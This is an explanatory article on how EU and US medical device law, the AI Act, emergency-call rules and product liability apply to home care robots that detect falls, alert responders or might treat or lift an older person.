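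The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption twice in January 2026, and the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically classed software as a device if it supported urgent decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that little has changed, because the FDA's examples of devices still include software for urgent situations. One example predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which is less urgent than a warning of a stroke in progress.

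A robot that treats people is a medical device. Under its 2022 policy, the FDA already regulates apps that control an insulin pump and sorts devices into three classes, the highest of which needs approval before sale. The FDA does not enforce its rules on simple medication reminders, and it does not count a first-aid encyclopaedia as a device. The robot could read out a general page on broken hips, but if it examined the woman and told her what to do about her own hip, it would be giving the patient-specific advice that the FDA regulates.

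| Version | EU medical device law | AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Probably outside, if the maker claims no medical purpose | Probably not high-risk | Unclear; alerts sent by a person escape enforcement |
| Assessing | Device, class IIa or higher | High-risk | Usually a device; some questionnaires escape enforcement |
| Treating | Device; probably class III if it diagnoses and treats by itself | High-risk from class IIa | Device |

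### May a robot ring the emergency number?

The EU and the United States seem to have no general rule written for care robots that call the emergency services. Cars are the closest precedent. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to include eCall, which automatically calls 112 after a serious crash, without waiting for anyone to confirm it, and opens a voice link to the operator.

US federal law bans most automated or recorded-voice calls to 911 but exempts calls made for emergency purposes. If a robot calls because a woman isn't responding to it, the call should qualify for the exemption, and probably still would if she turned out to be asleep. A maker whose robot repeatedly called 911 after mistaking piles of laundry for a person would have a weaker defence.

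Rules on verifying alarms mostly concern burglary. Florida, for example, requires monitoring companies to call the premises before they contact the police about a burglar alarm. Neither EU-wide law nor US federal law imposes an equivalent duty for medical alarms, so who checks a robot's alert usually depends on the contract with the call centre and on local practice. A maker should ask an ambulance service before setting its robot to call the service directly, since a dispatcher may not know what to do with a recorded message.

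The robot should also identify itself. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required makers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A dispatcher who knows the caller is a machine can ask to speak to the woman, or look through the camera if the service allows it.

Japan's industry and health ministries have included home devices that detect falls and send alerts outside the home in their priorities for developing care robots. These priorities guide development and funding. They encourage devices that report falls but do not give a robot permission to treat anyone.

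### How does product liability work?

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Pliauskaite (2024) confirms in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that software, including AI systems, counts as a product.

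This no-fault liability has existed in Europe since 1985, but EUbusiness notes that injured people have struggled to gather evidence about new technologies. Courts can now order a maker to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The maker can still try to rebut the presumption. It can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

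The directive does not cover services as such. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the 2022 proposal, explains why the EU wanted to include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the robot's sound analysis runs on a remote server and the server fails, the maker may be liable as if a part had broken. If a human operator at a call centre ignores the robot's alert, the ordinary law of negligence applies, and the injured person has to show that the operator or the employer was careless.

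### A missed fall

Suppose the woman falls at nine in the evening, the robot doesn't notice, and her daughter finds her at ten the next morning with a broken hip, pressure sores and kidney injury. Under the directive, if a product is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it is relevant to whether the product is defective. This rule clearly fits a dedicated fall alarm, but it is less clear whether it fits a companion robot whose alarm is an extra, especially if the maker warned, as LOVOT's does, that the robot may miss falls. A warning affects what people can expect, but a court could give it little weight if the maker advertised peace of mind.

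One missed fall doesn't prove a defect, since no detector catches every fall. She would have a stronger case if the robot missed far more falls than its maker claimed, or if it failed in an ordinary situation such as a dark kitchen.

She also has to show what harm the delay caused. The maker would owe her nothing for the broken hip, because the fall caused that, but it might have to compensate her for the pressure sores and kidney injury.

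Causation is hardest to prove in a cardiac arrest. Suppose a woman would have had a 20 per cent chance of survival with prompt help, but the robot's mistake delayed it by ten minutes. If her chance falls by 6 per cent with each minute of delay, the Dutch figure, it drops to about 11 per cent. In an English court, her family's claim would fail because she would probably have died even with prompt help. French courts can award compensation for a lost chance, so her family might recover about a tenth of the full amount, reflecting the 9 percentage points she lost.

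The care provider could be liable if it left the robot uncharged or never tested the alarm. The daughter's liability depends on national law and on what responsibilities she took on. She is unlikely to be liable just for giving her mother a robot, but she might be if she agreed to be the only person on the call list and then left her phone off for a week.

### A false alarm and a broken door

In this case the robot mistakes a coat for a person, nobody answers its question, and a crew breaks down the door of an empty flat. The woman can claim for damage to her own property under the directive, even if the door costs less than 500 euros, because the directive dropped the old rules' threshold of that amount. The directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, so a care home would have to rely on its contract or on negligence.

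It would still be hard for her to prove a defect. If a fall alarm should ring even when only 12 per cent of its alerts are real, as in the earlier example, a single false alert is a normal result of a reasonable design. The maker would be more likely to be liable if it knew that coats triggered false alerts and failed to correct the software. If the robot had sent a clear picture of the coat, the operator might be at fault instead for sending the crew.

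The crew will rarely have to pay for the door if it reasonably believed that someone was in danger. In England, for example, police can enter without a warrant to save life or limb. The woman or her insurer would probably pay, so it makes more sense to spend money on a key safe or a remotely controlled lock than on a lawsuit.

### An injury caused by lifting

If the robot pulls her up and displaces a broken hip, the link between the machine and the injury is much easier to prove. The robot's classification can then decide whether the claimant must also prove a defect. If the maker sold the lifting function without a check that safety law required to prevent such injuries, a court would presume the robot defective. The maker could then owe much more in damages than it saved by skipping the check.

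Responsibility is more divided if a remote operator controlled the arms. The operator's employer may be liable because the operator ordered the lift when she complained of hip pain, and the maker may be liable if the grip slipped. If both are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either, and they can divide it between themselves. A care provider that substantially modifies the robot, for example by adding its own lifting software, can become liable as a maker.

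A family might also use a robot designed to fetch things to lift someone, despite a warning in the manual. The maker has to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee, and people will predictably try this with any robot with strong enough arms. If the robot enforced a weight limit, that would protect both the person being lifted and the maker better than the warning.

### A failure to act

Suppose instead that the robot sends its alert promptly and then stands beside her while she bleeds, although its arms could have held a towel to the wound. If the maker promised only an alert, the robot is probably not defective. Under the directive, a better product on the market doesn't by itself make another one defective. If the maker had advertised that the robot could stop bleeding, its failure to try would be strong evidence of a defect.

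In Germany and France, failing to help someone in danger can be a crime. This duty doesn't fall on a robot, because a robot is not a person, and the robot's maker is not at the scene. But the duty may apply to a remote operator who watches over a video link as an older woman bleeds. The operator might satisfy it by calling an ambulance and telling her to press on the wound, but might breach it by closing the link and doing nothing.

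### Do protections for rescuers cover a machine?

Every American state has a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who give emergency help from some legal claims. These laws generally cover a person who acts in good faith and without pay, and they usually exclude gross negligence. A neighbour who follows the robot's instructions and breaks the patient's rib during chest compressions would normally be protected. The company that sold the robot fits neither the wording nor the purpose of these laws, because it acted for profit and long before the emergency.

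England and Wales have a weaker protection. Since 2015, courts hearing a negligence claim have had to consider whether the person accused of negligence was acting heroically in an emergency. This rule doesn't give anyone immunity, and it would not help a robot's maker facing a no-fault claim.

A US federal law passed in 2000 protects people from liability when they use an automated defibrillator in an emergency. It also protects whoever acquired the device, on conditions that include proper maintenance. A similar law for robots could protect a neighbour who uses one in an emergency, and a daughter or care home that kept it in good order, while leaving the maker responsible for its design. That division seems sensible because the maker can test the robot before an emergency, which the neighbour can't do.

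### Does the law push makers towards alerting only?

In all three sets of rules, a maker usually takes on more work as its robot moves from reporting to assessing to treating. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) says that avoiding the medical device rules can significantly affect a product's costs, launch date and market strategy. The maker's liability risk also rises when the robot acts, because it is easier to prove that a robot's arm broke a hip than that a late alert caused a kidney injury.

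This is evidence that the law gives makers a reason to limit what their robots do, but it doesn't show whether they do so for that reason. Loeb & Loeb, a law firm, writes about wellness products in general and gives no figures. LOVOT's maker says that its fall feature is not an emergency call system, but it may say this either because it is worried about regulation or because the feature can miss falls. The robots described earlier can't reliably lift a person or stop bleeding, so most makers would limit them to alerts even if the law allowed more.

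Strict rules have not kept treatment machines such as insulin pumps and wearable defibrillators off the market. In the United States, the strictest route, full federal approval, also gives manufacturers legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that this approval blocks many state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. A robot sold outside the device rules does not get this protection.

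The law may do more harm by making alerts vague. A maker that wants to avoid the device rules has a reason to have its robot report "unusual activity in the kitchen" when the software has detected slurred speech and a drooping face. The responder would then not get the details that most justify sending an ambulance. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting a robot report what it saw and heard, such as "she is on the floor and her speech is slurred", without treating the report as a diagnosis.
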